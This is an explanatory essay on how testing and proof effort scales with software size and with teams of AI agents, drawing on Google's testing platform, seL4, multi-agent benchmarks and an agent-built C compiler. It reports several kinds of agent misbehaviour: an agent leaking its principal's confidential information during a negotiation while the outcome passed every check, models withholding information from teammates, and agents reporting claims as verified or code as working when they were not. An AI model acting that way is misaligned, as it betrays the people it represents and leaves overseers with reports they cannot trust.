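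In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) identified 22 such failures at 11 organisations. The incident reports were often vague, so they had to use their best judgment. The failures included at least 4 of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the 22, and the longest failure lasted over three days.

The example with one client and one server involves two components and only a few settings, so the number of conditions is small. The failure is hard to find because most of the settings can take many values and a test must continue long after the surge. If a tester tries ten values for each of five settings, such as the queue limit, the timeout, the number of retries, the normal load and the size of the surge, there are 100,000 combinations. At 45 minutes each, as in the simulated scenario, one test machine would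 need more than eight years. Isaacs and colleagues therefore start with a mathematical model that takes seconds to run, then use simulations to narrow the search before anyone tests the real service.

Failures can also spread through many components when each step needs only a few conditions. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes an outage at Amazon Web Services in July 2024. During a routine upgrade, a management program restarted some servers and moved their data to others. Because of a bug, it put too many small pieces of data on a few servers. Those servers' status reports became so large that they arrived late, and the management program treated the servers as failed. It removed them and moved their data again, which caused the same problem on the servers that received it.

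An ordinary test is unlikely to contain the whole chain, so Qian and colleagues built a tool that looks for the links separately. One test might show that losing a server leads to badly distributed data, and another that badly distributed data leads to the loss of a server. The tool joins the two into a loop. It found 15 previously unknown loops in five widely used systems, and developers have confirmed five. Checking links takes far fewer tests than checking every possible chain, but the tool can join two links whose conditions are incompatible. An approximate check makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

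### Factors that nobody can list

Ordinary software that AI agents write still has inputs and settings that a tester can list, so covering arrays work for it as they do for other code. NIST's figures for how many conditions it takes to trigger a fault may not apply as well, since they come from software that people wrote. If agents find and remove the simple faults before release, the remaining ones may need more conditions than the faults in NIST's data.

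Combinatorial testing is harder to apply to software made of interacting agents. Kuhn and Reilly state that it requires failures to depend on only a few conditions and testers to be able to list the possible conditions from a specification. The shop's developers could list the bank's delay, the stock level, the number of buyers and which tools are working, but not everything a customer might write. A message such as "I'll take it if it arrives by Friday, otherwise try the blue one" doesn't correspond to one value of any obvious factor.

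Testers can sort messages into categories, for example by language or by whether the customer sets a condition. They already group numerical inputs into ranges and assume that all values in a range lead to the same behaviour. But with a language model, two messages in the same category may lead to different actions, and nobody can tell beforehand which differences in wording matter. Until testers have a list of factors, they can't say how many of them it takes to cause a failure, so the finding that six are enough has no clear meaning for conversations between agents.

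Agents may also behave differently when a test is repeated. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, a tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it, so ten tests become 290 runs. The number of runs still grows logarithmically, though with a larger coefficient, and computers can do the extra runs. Judging the results is harder to automate. The script that compares charges with shipments is only a partial oracle, so somebody may have to read the conversations from all 290 runs.

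## How testing and proof effort has grown in measured systems

Few organisations have published figures for how much checking they did as their software grew. The most detailed figures come from Google's automatic tests and from seL4, a small operating-system kernel that researchers proved correct. Google measured computation, while the seL4 researchers measured lines of proof and people's time, so the two sets of figures can't be combined into one curve.

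### Test runs at Google

*Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao et al., 2017) describes how Google tested about two billion lines of code, most of it in a single shared codebase. On an average day, the company's Test Automation Platform ran 150 million tests for more than 13,000 projects. The platform at first tested every change separately, but its engineers found that the computing load was growing quadratically.

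The reason is simple multiplication. If developers submit *C* changes a day and each change triggers *T* tests, the number of test runs per day is

*R* = *C* × *T*

Suppose every test runs on every change. If the number of changes per day, *C* = *ct*, and the number of tests, *T* = *dt*, both grow in proportion to time *t*, then the number of test runs per day is *R* = *CT* = *cdt*². A company with 1,000 changes a day and 10,000 tests needs 10 million runs a day. When both numbers have doubled, it needs 40 million.

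Testing one version of the software takes work proportional to the number of tests, and the load is quadratic because the number of versions grows too, not because components interact. It is therefore the work of keeping a system checked while people keep changing it. For the load to grow with the square of code size, both changes and tests must grow in proportion to the code. Memon and colleagues describe both as growing roughly linearly over time, but they don't publish the yearly figures needed to estimate an exponent.

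*Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's demand for testing still grows by a double-digit percentage every year without intervention. This annual rate is not a scaling exponent, but the two are related. If changes and tests each grew by 10% a year, and every change ran every test, test runs would grow by 21% a year.

### Selection, batching and caching

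For each change, Google runs only the tests whose code depends, directly or indirectly, on a changed file. Google's Micco reports in *Advances in Continuous Integration Testing @Google* that the median change affects 38 tests, but 1% of changes affect about 56,000 or more. That 1% alone adds over 550 tests to the average number affected per change. Selecting tests this way reduces the testing load, but the load still grows quadratically if the average change keeps affecting the same share of a growing pool of tests.

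Developers learn nothing new from most of those selected tests. In one month of data from 2016, only 1.23% of tests detected a newly introduced fault or a repair. Memon and colleagues also found that tests more than ten dependency steps from the changed code hardly ever broke. This supports the view that good structure keeps most interactions local, although a change to widely used core code can still affect almost everything.

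Batching reduces the load further. The platform collects many changes and runs each affected test once, on the latest version. With *B* batches a day, it does at most *B* × *T* runs, however many changes developers submit. If *B* stays fixed, the load grows no faster than the number of tests.

Batching delays test results. Google started a batch about every 45 minutes at busy times, but Memon and colleagues saw delays of up to nine hours. Batching also makes it harder to tell which change caused a test to fail. If a batch contains 16 changes and the test is reliable, an engineer can find the faulty change in four more runs by repeatedly halving the list. During that time, other developers may build on the faulty code.

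Caching saves the results of individual build steps so that later builds with the same inputs can reuse them. It works well with batching because all the tests in a batch use the same version of the code. But Kondareddy and colleagues describe how a compiler can occasionally produce a bad file without reporting an error. The cache then supplies that file to later builds, so rerunning the build right away produces the same failure.

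Google has since added a statistical model that predicts which tests are likely to break. Running the top-ranked quarter of the tests found 85% of the faulty changes, compared with 56% for a random quarter. Random selection does fairly well because one faulty change often breaks several tests. For example, if a change breaks three tests, a random quarter has a 58% chance of including at least one. With the model's selection run about every 20 minutes, the median time to detect a fault fell from 107 minutes to 37.

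The full test runs continue, so they can still catch failures the model misses. Micco describes a more radical plan to make full runs rare and release software based on the predicted probability that the skipped tests would have passed. That would save much more computation, but the team would have to accept less assurance.

Automatic tests also create work for people. Flaky tests can both pass and fail on identical code, and Micco reports that about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result. If such results were independent, at least one flaky result would appear in 14% of full runs for a project with 10 tests, and in 78% for a project with 100 tests. Google used between 2% and 16% of its testing computation to rerun flaky tests, and developers still lost time investigating false alarms.

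Agents write both changes and tests, so they could increase both factors in the multiplication. In an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, two software builders cite an analysis of 28 million automated workflows by CircleCI, which runs builds and tests for other companies. The number of workflows rose by 59%, while the median team's activity on its main branch, the version of the code teams normally release from, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years.

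These figures are consistent with agents producing more code than teams can get ready for release, but they don't show that agents are the cause. A scaling exponent can't be calculated from them either, because a workflow can contain any number of tests and CircleCI's figures don't include the size of the software. If the number of changes and the number of tests both rose by 59%, running every test on every change would take about 2.5 times as many test runs.

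### The growth of the seL4 proofs

The seL4 kernel controls which programs can use a computer's memory, processor and devices. Its main proof shows that the C code can do only what a formal specification allows. *Proof Statistics*, published by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, reports that seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 of those lines and was about 200,000 lines long.

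*Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) reports that the proofs had grown to more than 600,000 lines, for a kernel of about 10,000 lines of C. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) reports that they had grown to well over a million lines by 2023.

The figures for 2009 and 2017 give an exponent of about 8, but most of the growth reflects a higher level of assurance rather than a larger kernel. Between those years, the researchers added proofs that programs can't read or change data without permission, and they extended the work to new features and hardware.

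The hours are also hard to determine. Klein and colleagues put the original verification at about 20 person-years. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) attributes 11 of these to seL4 itself, because much of the rest went into libraries that other projects can reuse. It counts 165,000 lines of proof as manually written and the remainder as generated. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a later kernel feature that required about a person-year of renewed proof work.

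The figures for a more recent project are similarly hard to compare. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. An early version had 4,400 lines of C and 194,000 lines of proof, and the later one has 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of proof. The later proof total combines separate proofs for two types of processor, so dividing the growth rates would not give a meaningful exponent. Still, the proof grew fastest where the developers added optimisations.

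### Proof size and statement size

A better way to measure scaling is to compare many theorems within one project. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) did this for 15,018 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, from four parts of the seL4 work and two other software proofs. The study found that proof size grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement being proved.

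*Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) defines the size of a statement as the number of different definitions needed to write it, including the definitions that those rely on, with each counted once. "No customer pays for an item that cannot be shipped" is a short sentence, but its size would include the definitions of payment, item and shipping, and the definitions beneath them, such as reservations and stock levels. The size of a proof is the number of lines needed to state and prove the lemma and every other lemma it depends on in the same project.

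One of the seL4 theorems states that certain properties of the kernel's design always hold. Its statement has a size of 949 and its proof takes 32,214 lines. The curve Matichuk fitted to the 2,790 lemmas in that part of the work is

proof lines = 0.04325*s*² − 4.399*s* + 100.4

where *s* is the size of the statement. The curve predicts about 34,900 lines for a statement of size 949 and 7,750 for one half as large, so doubling the statement multiplies the proof by 4.5.

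The curve fits very well, partly because of how Matichuk counted. Lemmas often mention definitions that their proofs don't use, and he left these out. For the confidentiality proofs, the curve explains 73% of the variation in proof size with this adjustment and 15% without it. Nobody knows which definitions a proof will use until it is finished, so the adjusted size can't be used directly to forecast effort. The lemmas also aren't independent observations, because large proofs include the lines of the smaller ones they build on.

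The multiplier also differs greatly between projects. A proof about a program that solves logic problems took 21,788 lines for a statement of size 57, whereas the seL4 integrity proof took 8,116 lines for a statement of size 1,083. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues applied the same method to a public archive of 215 proof projects. For about half of the projects, the quadratic curve explained less than 50% of the variation or there were too few lemmas to fit one. The best fits were mainly in software verification, so the pattern may hold for proofs about programs but not for proofs in general.

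### From statements to code

Klein and colleagues combine the quadratic result with two linear ones. For individual kernel functions, specification length grew in proportion to the amount of C code. Across six parts of the project, human effort grew in proportion to the lines of proof. Together, these results suggest that human proof effort grows with the square of code size. But one study counted lines of specification and another counted definitions, and Klein and colleagues say that more work is needed to connect the studies.

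Code can also grow while the statement to be proved stays the same size. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* gives the example of sorting. A simple sorting program and a much longer, faster one must meet the same specification, which is that the output is in order and contains exactly the original items. The longer program may need a longer proof, but the square law for statements doesn't determine how much longer.

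Dividing a system into modules can remove the square altogether. If proving a specification of size *S* takes *S*² units of effort, then proving *k* modules with specifications of size *S*/*k* takes

*k* × (*S*/*k*)² = *S*²/*k*

A single specification of size 1,000 would take a million units of effort, while ten of size 100 would take 100,000 in total. If the system then grows by adding modules of size 100, each adds 10,000 units, so total effort grows linearly. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, uses this reasoning to justify small modules with narrow interfaces.

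The calculation leaves out the work of proving that the modules work together, and dividing a specification usually increases its total size. Some systems are also hard to divide. In the seL4 kernel, almost everything is connected to everything else, and much of the effort went into proving properties of the whole kernel. The quadratic result therefore comes largely from software whose designers could do little to limit interactions.

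A longer proof does not necessarily take more human effort when AI agents help write it. Two researchers used AI agents to complete the xv6 proof in under four months, even though it has roughly ten times as many lines of proof per line of code as the original seL4 proof.

### COCOMO II and the dispute over scale

Cost models are the other common source of exponents. In COCOMO II, the exponent starts at 0.91 and rises with five ratings:

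exponent = 0.91 + 0.01 × (sum of the five ratings)

The ratings concern how familiar the kind of project is, how flexible its requirements are, how far the team has settled the architecture and its risks, how well people work together and how mature their working methods are. Doubling the amount of code has these effects:

| Project conditions | Exponent | Total effort | Effort per line |
|---|---|---|---|
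| Most favourable | 0.91 | 1.88 times | 6% less |
| The manual's average large project | 1.15 | 2.22 times | 11% more |
| Least favourable | 1.226 | 2.34 times | 17% more |

The USC Center for Software Engineering calibrated the model's numbers to 161 projects, but the form of the equation is an assumption. The person who rates a project sets its exponent through those ratings, and no one has measured that project at two sizes to check the exponent.

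Researchers have long disagreed about whether large projects are less efficient. Banker and Kemerer argued in *Scale Economies in New Software Development* (1989) that both sides can be right, because efficiency may rise with size up to some point and fall beyond it. A larger project can spread the overhead of planning and tools over more code, but eventually the extra coordination outweighs that saving. If so, a single exponent fitted to all projects depends partly on the mix of small and large projects in the sample. Jørgensen and Kitchenham showed that the exponent can also change with the direction of the regression.

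### Defects and module size

Defect counts might be a more direct measure of how much there is to check. *An Investigation into the Functional Form of the Size-Defect Relationship for Software Modules* (Koru et al., 2009) found that larger modules had more defects, but fewer in proportion to their size. For example, if defects grew as module size to the power 0.8, a module twice as large would have 1.74 times as many defects, or 13% fewer per line.

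A system twice as large could still have more than 1.74 times as many defects, because systems usually grow by adding modules as well as enlarging them. Twice as many modules of the same size would have twice as many defects, and any faults between modules would add to that.

An exponent below 1 can also be a statistical artefact. If defects had nothing to do with size, the number per line would still fall as modules got larger, because size is the denominator. Errors in measuring size make a fitted slope flatter than the true one. Defect records contain only the faults that someone found, so if testers examine large modules less thoroughly per line, those modules will look better than they are. Defect counts also leave out the effort spent checking code that turned out to be correct, and nearly all test runs at Google are checks of this kind.

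### Why total effort is a poor guide to checking effort

The exponents in these studies rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| What grew | Compared with | Exponent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs per day at Google | Changes and tests growing together | 2 | Arithmetic, and a trend that engineers reported |
| Lines of proof | Definitions in the statement | About 2 | Curves fitted within six projects |
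| Lines of specification | Lines of C per kernel function | About 1 | Measured in one kernel |
| Human proof effort | Lines of proof | About 1 | Measured in one project |
| Human proof effort | Lines of code | About 2 | Inferred by combining the three results above |
| Total development effort | Lines of code | 0.91 to 1.226 | Assumed formula, calibrated to 161 projects |

Only the last row covers ordinary commercial software, and it combines design, programming, testing and management. At any given size, the exponent for total effort is the average of the exponents for these activities, weighted by their share of the hours. Suppose the total has an exponent of 1.15 and everything except checking grows linearly with the code. If checking takes half of the hours, its exponent is 1.3. If it takes a quarter, its exponent is 1.6, and if it takes a tenth, its exponent is 2.5. The same total exponent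 could therefore mean that checking grows only slightly faster than the code, or faster than its square.

Agents change each activity's share of total human effort, and therefore its weight in the overall exponent. In the project where checking accounts for a quarter of the hours and has an exponent of 1.6, suppose agents cut all the other human work by 90%. Checking takes as long as before but becomes 77% of the remaining work, and the exponent for total human effort rises from 1.15 to 1.46.

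## What interacting AI agents add to the cost

The measurements at Google and in the seL4 project were of conventional components. Language-model agents behave differently from one run to the next, and they decide as they run whom to ask and what to pass on. Software made of them may therefore take more checking than ordinary software with the same number of parts. Agents that write one large program together create a related problem, because each works on code that the others are changing.

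### A controlled comparison of agent teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks: web research, financial analysis, office tasks, planning in the game Minecraft, software repair and command-line work. It tested every combination of these benchmarks with nine language models and five ways of organising the agents, except that one model was no longer available for two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. All had the same tools and prompts and a matched budget, averaging 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words that a model reads or writes) per task.

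The table gives averages over all the benchmarks. A turn is one step in which an agent reasons and responds.

| Organisation | Who exchanges messages | Turns | Tasks completed | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 7.2 | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Nobody, and a final step joins the answers | 11.4 | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 26.1 | 47.7% | 7.8 |
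| Centralised | A coordinator with each agent | 27.7 | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator with each agent, plus some direct messages | 44.3 | 45.2% | 5.1 |

On average, the teams took many more turns than a single agent and did about as well or worse, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, a coordinator with three agents raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because the agents could study company filings, news and business operations separately. In Minecraft planning, independent agents lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%. A single agent could look up a recipe, put the materials in place and craft the item. A team split this into three jobs: one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and the third crafted the item, which was the only necessary step.

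Teams of agents rarely helped on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls this threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. If it holds for newer models, single agents will pass it on more tasks as models improve, and developers will have less reason to build teams. Using one agent instead of a team removes the work of checking how agents interact.

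### The law for turns

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of turns a team of *n* agents takes:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Kim and colleagues attribute the exponent to the number of possible messages between agents, which grows with the square of the team's size, as in Brooks's count. They say practical limits on communication keep the exponent below 2.

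The formula closely fits the averages it was based on, but those averages combine teams that work in very different ways. It predicts about 24 turns for any team of three, but three independent agents took 11.4 turns and three agents that debated with one another took 26.1. Changing how the agents communicated more than doubled the number of turns at the same team size.

The experiment's settings also determined much of the turn count. In the debates, three agents went through three rounds of three steps each, which allows 27 turns, and the measured average was 26.1. With the same settings, ten agents could take at most 90 turns, not 157, because the maximum grows in proportion to the number of agents. Kim and colleagues' formula for model calls in a debate is also linear in the number of agents. So the steep exponent probably comes largely from comparing teams that hardly communicate with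 slightly larger teams that communicate a lot.

Counting turns can underestimate the computation, though. If every agent in a debate reads what all the others wrote, the number of turns may grow linearly with the number of agents while the amount of reading grows with the square. Three agents read 6 messages per round in total, and ten read 90.

The values for six and ten agents are extrapolations. Kim and colleagues tested two Gemini models in teams of up to nine agents, but they did so to see how well the teams performed. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, a team under a coordinator improved little with more than five agents.

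The number of turns also measures how much the agents coordinate, not how much people check. A team that takes 157 turns may still produce one answer, which a person can check as quickly as a single agent's answer. Human effort grows with the number of turns only if somebody has to read the transcript, for example because the answer alone doesn't show whether the agents broke a rule while producing it.

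### What error amplification means

The figures of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a team with a coordinator estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the transcripts. They don't measure how often the agents fail. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, only about 1.2 times the single agent's rate of 53.4%.

Error amplification did not predict performance by itself once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams. It had some predictive value in combination with the single agent's success rate, but that result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing 19 effects at once. The test was also weak because Kim and colleagues used a single amplification figure for each way of organising agents across all six benchmarks, which gave the analysis only five different values.

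A coordinator compares the agents' work before combining it, and this caught many omissions. Agents failed to use information they already had at a rate of 8.3% with a coordinator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% with a coordinator, 3.2% in debates and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had both a coordinator and direct messages between agents. Adding direct messages to a team that already had a coordinator made its coordination worse. This supports the view that designers can limit the checking effort that interactions add, since a coordinator reads one report from each agent, however many pairs of agents could interact.

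### Failures in recorded runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces, which are complete records of a run, from seven multi-agent systems. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, not recognising that the task is finished, ignoring requirements |
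| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, guessing instead of asking |
| Weak verification | 24% | Checking wrongly, checking too little, stopping too early |

The share of failures due to interactions is probably lower than 32%. The largest type in that group, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, accounts for 13 of the 32 points, and an agent working alone can fail in the same way. Without it, misalignment accounts for 19% of failures. Most failures in these teams were therefore not emergent, although 19% is still too many for a tester to ignore.

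The study also shows how much human work it takes to read what agents do. The first 150 traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and six experts each spent over 20 hours on them, or at least 48 minutes of expert time per trace. At that rate, the whole collection would have taken more than 1,300 hours. Cemri and colleagues made a study of this size possible by having a language model, OpenAI's o1, label the rest. It found 77% of the failures that human experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct.

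ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company, produced a chess program that passed superficial checks, such as whether it compiled, but didn't follow the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a step that compared the result with the purpose of the task, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6%. Giving the agents clearer roles raised it by 9.4%, with the same underlying model in both cases. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites these failures, along with research on industrial accidents, to argue that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

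Most of these traces come from GPT-4o and models of similar age, but agents based on 2026 models still rarely check one another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had its own private files. No agent in any run went back to a source on its own initiative to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" after reading only what another agent had quoted from them. Checks took place when the rules of the exchange enforced them, for example when a program compared two results and rejected a mismatch.

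Lead agents also often submitted their work before hearing back from the agents they had contacted, and this happened more in larger teams. This is one of the few direct observations of a type of fault becoming more common as agents are added. However, Shekkizhar and colleagues relied heavily on automatic labelling, and their claims are about which failures occur, not how often.

The results suggest a lower limit on the work of checking. In one dispute over a service failure, the customer's agent and the supplier's agent filed matching settlements for $24,000 that passed all ten checks of the outcome, but the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information during the negotiation, which a check of the final agreement could not detect. If every agent can betray the party it represents while the joint result looks right, each agent's conduct has to be checked, so the effort grows at least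 in proportion to the number of agents.

Greater intelligence may not solve these problems by itself. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested teams of agents that could help each other at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, because some capable models withheld information without gaining anything by it. Both models are now old, but the remedies will probably stay useful for longer because they depended on design. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the results of the models that lacked skill, and small rewards for sharing helped those that withheld information.

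Some failures are easy for machines to detect. AAIF, an industry group linked to the Linux Foundation, reports that Amazon examined more than 6,000 failed agent runs and found that endless loops and timeouts caused nearly a third of them. A timer can detect these with almost no effort, but somebody has to read or recompute the content of a confident report to find that it is based on a false claim.

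### More agents on the same application

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied team size over a wider range, from 1 to 32 agents. The teams built eight web applications, including a shop, a library system and a birthday reminder. The prompts, roles and model stayed the same.

The number of tokens per agent fell and then rose as agents were added. It was lowest at about eight agents for seven of the applications and at six for the other, a system for booking cinema tickets. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benefits of working in parallel outweigh the overhead of coordination up to about that many agents.

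That doesn't make eight the best team size. Total tokens kept rising as the team grew, so a single agent used the fewest. Tokens per agent can fall simply because more agents share a fixed amount of work, such as reading the requirements. Wu and colleagues didn't report how team size affected the applications' quality, so we don't know whether the extra tokens improved them.

The scaling exponent is 1 at the team size where tokens per agent are lowest, so total tokens there grow in proportion to the number of agents. The exponent is below 1 for smaller teams and above 1 for larger ones. A researcher who tested only teams of one to six would have reported that tokens per agent fall as teams grow, and one who tested only teams of 12 to 32 would have reported that they rise. Banker and Kemerer gave a similar explanation for the disagreement about large software projects.

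Wu and colleagues then organised agents as a "surgical team", like the one Brooks recommended for people, with a coordinator and specialists who seldom talk to each other directly. The number of communication links then grows linearly with the team. They tried this on five applications, and compared it with MetaGPT, an older system in which agents play fixed roles, and with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent:

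| Comparison | Required functions completed | Tokens | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical team | 84% | 7,637 | 136 |
| MetaGPT | 51% | 1,896 | 24 |
| Surgical team, second test | 85.7% | 7,437 | 215 |
| Claude Code | 82.0% | 7,280 | 160 |

The surgical team clearly did better than MetaGPT but used four times as many tokens. It had no clear advantage over Claude Code, since a difference of under four points across five applications could easily be chance. The token figures in that comparison are also doubtful, because both systems supposedly used 1,174 tokens for one application, too few to write the more than 800 lines of code each produced.

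Wu and colleagues didn't vary the size of the surgical team, and they warn that linear growth in links doesn't imply linear growth in total cost. Both their study and the one by Kim and colleagues put more agents on tasks of a fixed size, so they show how dividing the same work among more agents affects cost, but not what happens when a system grows because it has more to do.

### Test runs for behaviour that varies

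If a test of ordinary code passed yesterday and fails today, something has usually changed. With an agent, the difference may be chance, so a tester has to compare success rates instead of single results. On two benchmarks, Kim and colleagues could run only 20 tasks per configuration, which left each success rate uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. For a success rate near 50%, reducing it to 5 points takes almost 400 runs, and to 1 point about 9,600.

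Suppose a developer changes the prompt of the online shop's ordering agent, and this doubles its failure rate from 5% to 10%. By the usual statistical standards, a tester needs about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For code that always behaves the same way, running each test once before and once after the change would be enough.

If testers run the whole shop on a random sample of orders, the number of runs they need doesn't depend on how many agents the shop has. About 60 orders without a failure give 95% confidence that no more than 5% of orders fail. If every agent handles part of each order, the computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. Over 60 orders, 3 agents do 180 pieces of work and 30 agents do 1,800.

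Testing each agent separately takes many more runs. For the failures of 30 agents to add up to no more than 5% of orders, each agent can fail on at most one order in 600. Showing that takes about 1,800 runs without a failure for each agent, or 54,000 in total. A shop with three agents needs 180 runs for each, or 540 in total. Ten times as many agents therefore need a hundred times as many runs, an exponent of 2. Even then, the tests wouldn't reveal faults that arise only when agents interact, such as the sale of an item that was no longer in stock.

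Contracts let a designer combine proofs about ordinary components without weakening the guarantees, but agents' small chances of failure add up when the agents are combined.

After a change to one of the 30 agents, a tester could run that agent alone 1,800 times or run the whole shop 60 times, and either would involve 1,800 pieces of agent work. If a person has to judge the results, they would have 1,800 outputs to read with the first method but only 60 orders with the second. However, a failed order doesn't show which agent was at fault, and finding out may mean reading a long transcript.

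Agents can also change when nobody has touched the software around them. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, before Kim and colleagues could test it on their last two benchmarks. A company whose 30 agents all relied on that model would have had to replace it in all of them at once and retest the system, even if the system had not grown.

### Sixteen agents write a compiler

When agents write conventional software together, the difficulty is that every agent can break what the others have written.

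*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a test of this at Anthropic. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, in about 2,000 sessions over two weeks. This is the 100,000-line compiler that de Moura criticised for hard-coded values. It could compile Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The computation cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents per line.

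The agents had no coordinator. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file to a shared folder, and the version-control system stopped two agents from claiming the same task. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and merged its changes with the other agents' changes. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel is one large task, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, which meant that fifteen of them added nothing. kirancodes points out that merging changes through a shared repository doesn't avoid this kind of loss, because once one design choice is merged, work that relied on a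 different one has to be redone or thrown away. kirancodes also often sees agents repeatedly undo one another's decisions.

Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, a long-established compiler that can already compile Linux correctly, as an oracle. He had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and had the new compiler handle the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had handled. If it didn't, he could give GCC more of the files and try again. Different agents could then look for different bugs in different files.

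Some faults, called interaction faults, appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, though each file worked when GCC compiled the other. A program with 10,000 files has almost 50 million pairs, but a tester with a reliable oracle doesn't have to try each one. If exactly one pair is faulty, the tester can list the files and repeatedly halve the range to find the shortest stretch from the start of the list that still fails. This takes about 14 builds, and the last file in that stretch belongs to the pair. Keeping that file fixed and searching the earlier ones in the same way takes about 14 more, so finding a faulty pair takes about twice as many builds as finding a single faulty file.

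This is a strong reply to arguments that rest on the number of possible pairs, but it only covers finding the cause of a failure that has already appeared. A fault that doesn't show in the compiled kernel wouldn't prompt a search. The method also needs a trusted program that does the same job and can take over any part of it. Unlike the online shop, compilers have both such a program and decades of published tests, so they are close to the best case for machine checking.

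### New features that break old ones

Near the end of the project, the agents began to break existing functions frequently when they added something. Carlini set up automatic tests that every change had to pass, which helped, but new features and repairs still often broke older features. He concluded that the program had nearly reached the limit of what the model could handle. For example, the agents never got the compiler to produce code small enough for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. The limit was 32 kilobytes and the output exceeded 60, so the compiler passed that stage to GCC.

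If each addition is more likely to break something in a larger program, the work per addition rises as the program grows, and total effort grows faster than the code. The compiler fits this pattern, but it is a single project, and its last features were also the hardest, so difficulty as well as size could explain the trouble. Carlini didn't publish how many changes broke something at each stage, which would have helped separate the two effects.

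The limit also moves quickly. Early models in the Claude 4 series could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to write one that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 wrote one that compiled Linux, and stronger models have appeared since February 2026. So the program size at which one generation of agents loses control is poor evidence of a permanent law.

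Left alone, the agents would spend hours running tests, so Carlini gave them a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the suite. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could recognise when it had broken something, and different agents got different samples. If the samples are independent, sixteen agents together cover about 81% of the tests at 10% each, and about 15% at 1% each. As at Google, running fewer tests saves computation but delays the discovery of some faults.

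People did not read the code as the agents wrote it. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. He warned that the checking program had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. He watched for their mistakes and designed new tests for each type he found. He doesn't give his hours, so the project has no exponent for human effort. It does suggest that human work can grow more slowly than the code if new kinds of mistake become rarer as a program grows, but not if each new part of the program brings its own kinds.

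Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, later reviewed the code. According to Willison's (2026) summary in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner was generally impressed and thought that automating implementation makes design and stewardship more important. Carlini judged the code reasonable but well below what a Rust expert would write. The agents often wrote functions that already existed, so he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Duplicates matter for checking because fixing a fault in one copy leaves it in the others.

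### Complexity in projects that keep growing

An earlier study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain soon faded. Their code's complexity and the number of warnings from automatic analysis tools rose and stayed higher, and the study links these increases to the later slowdown.

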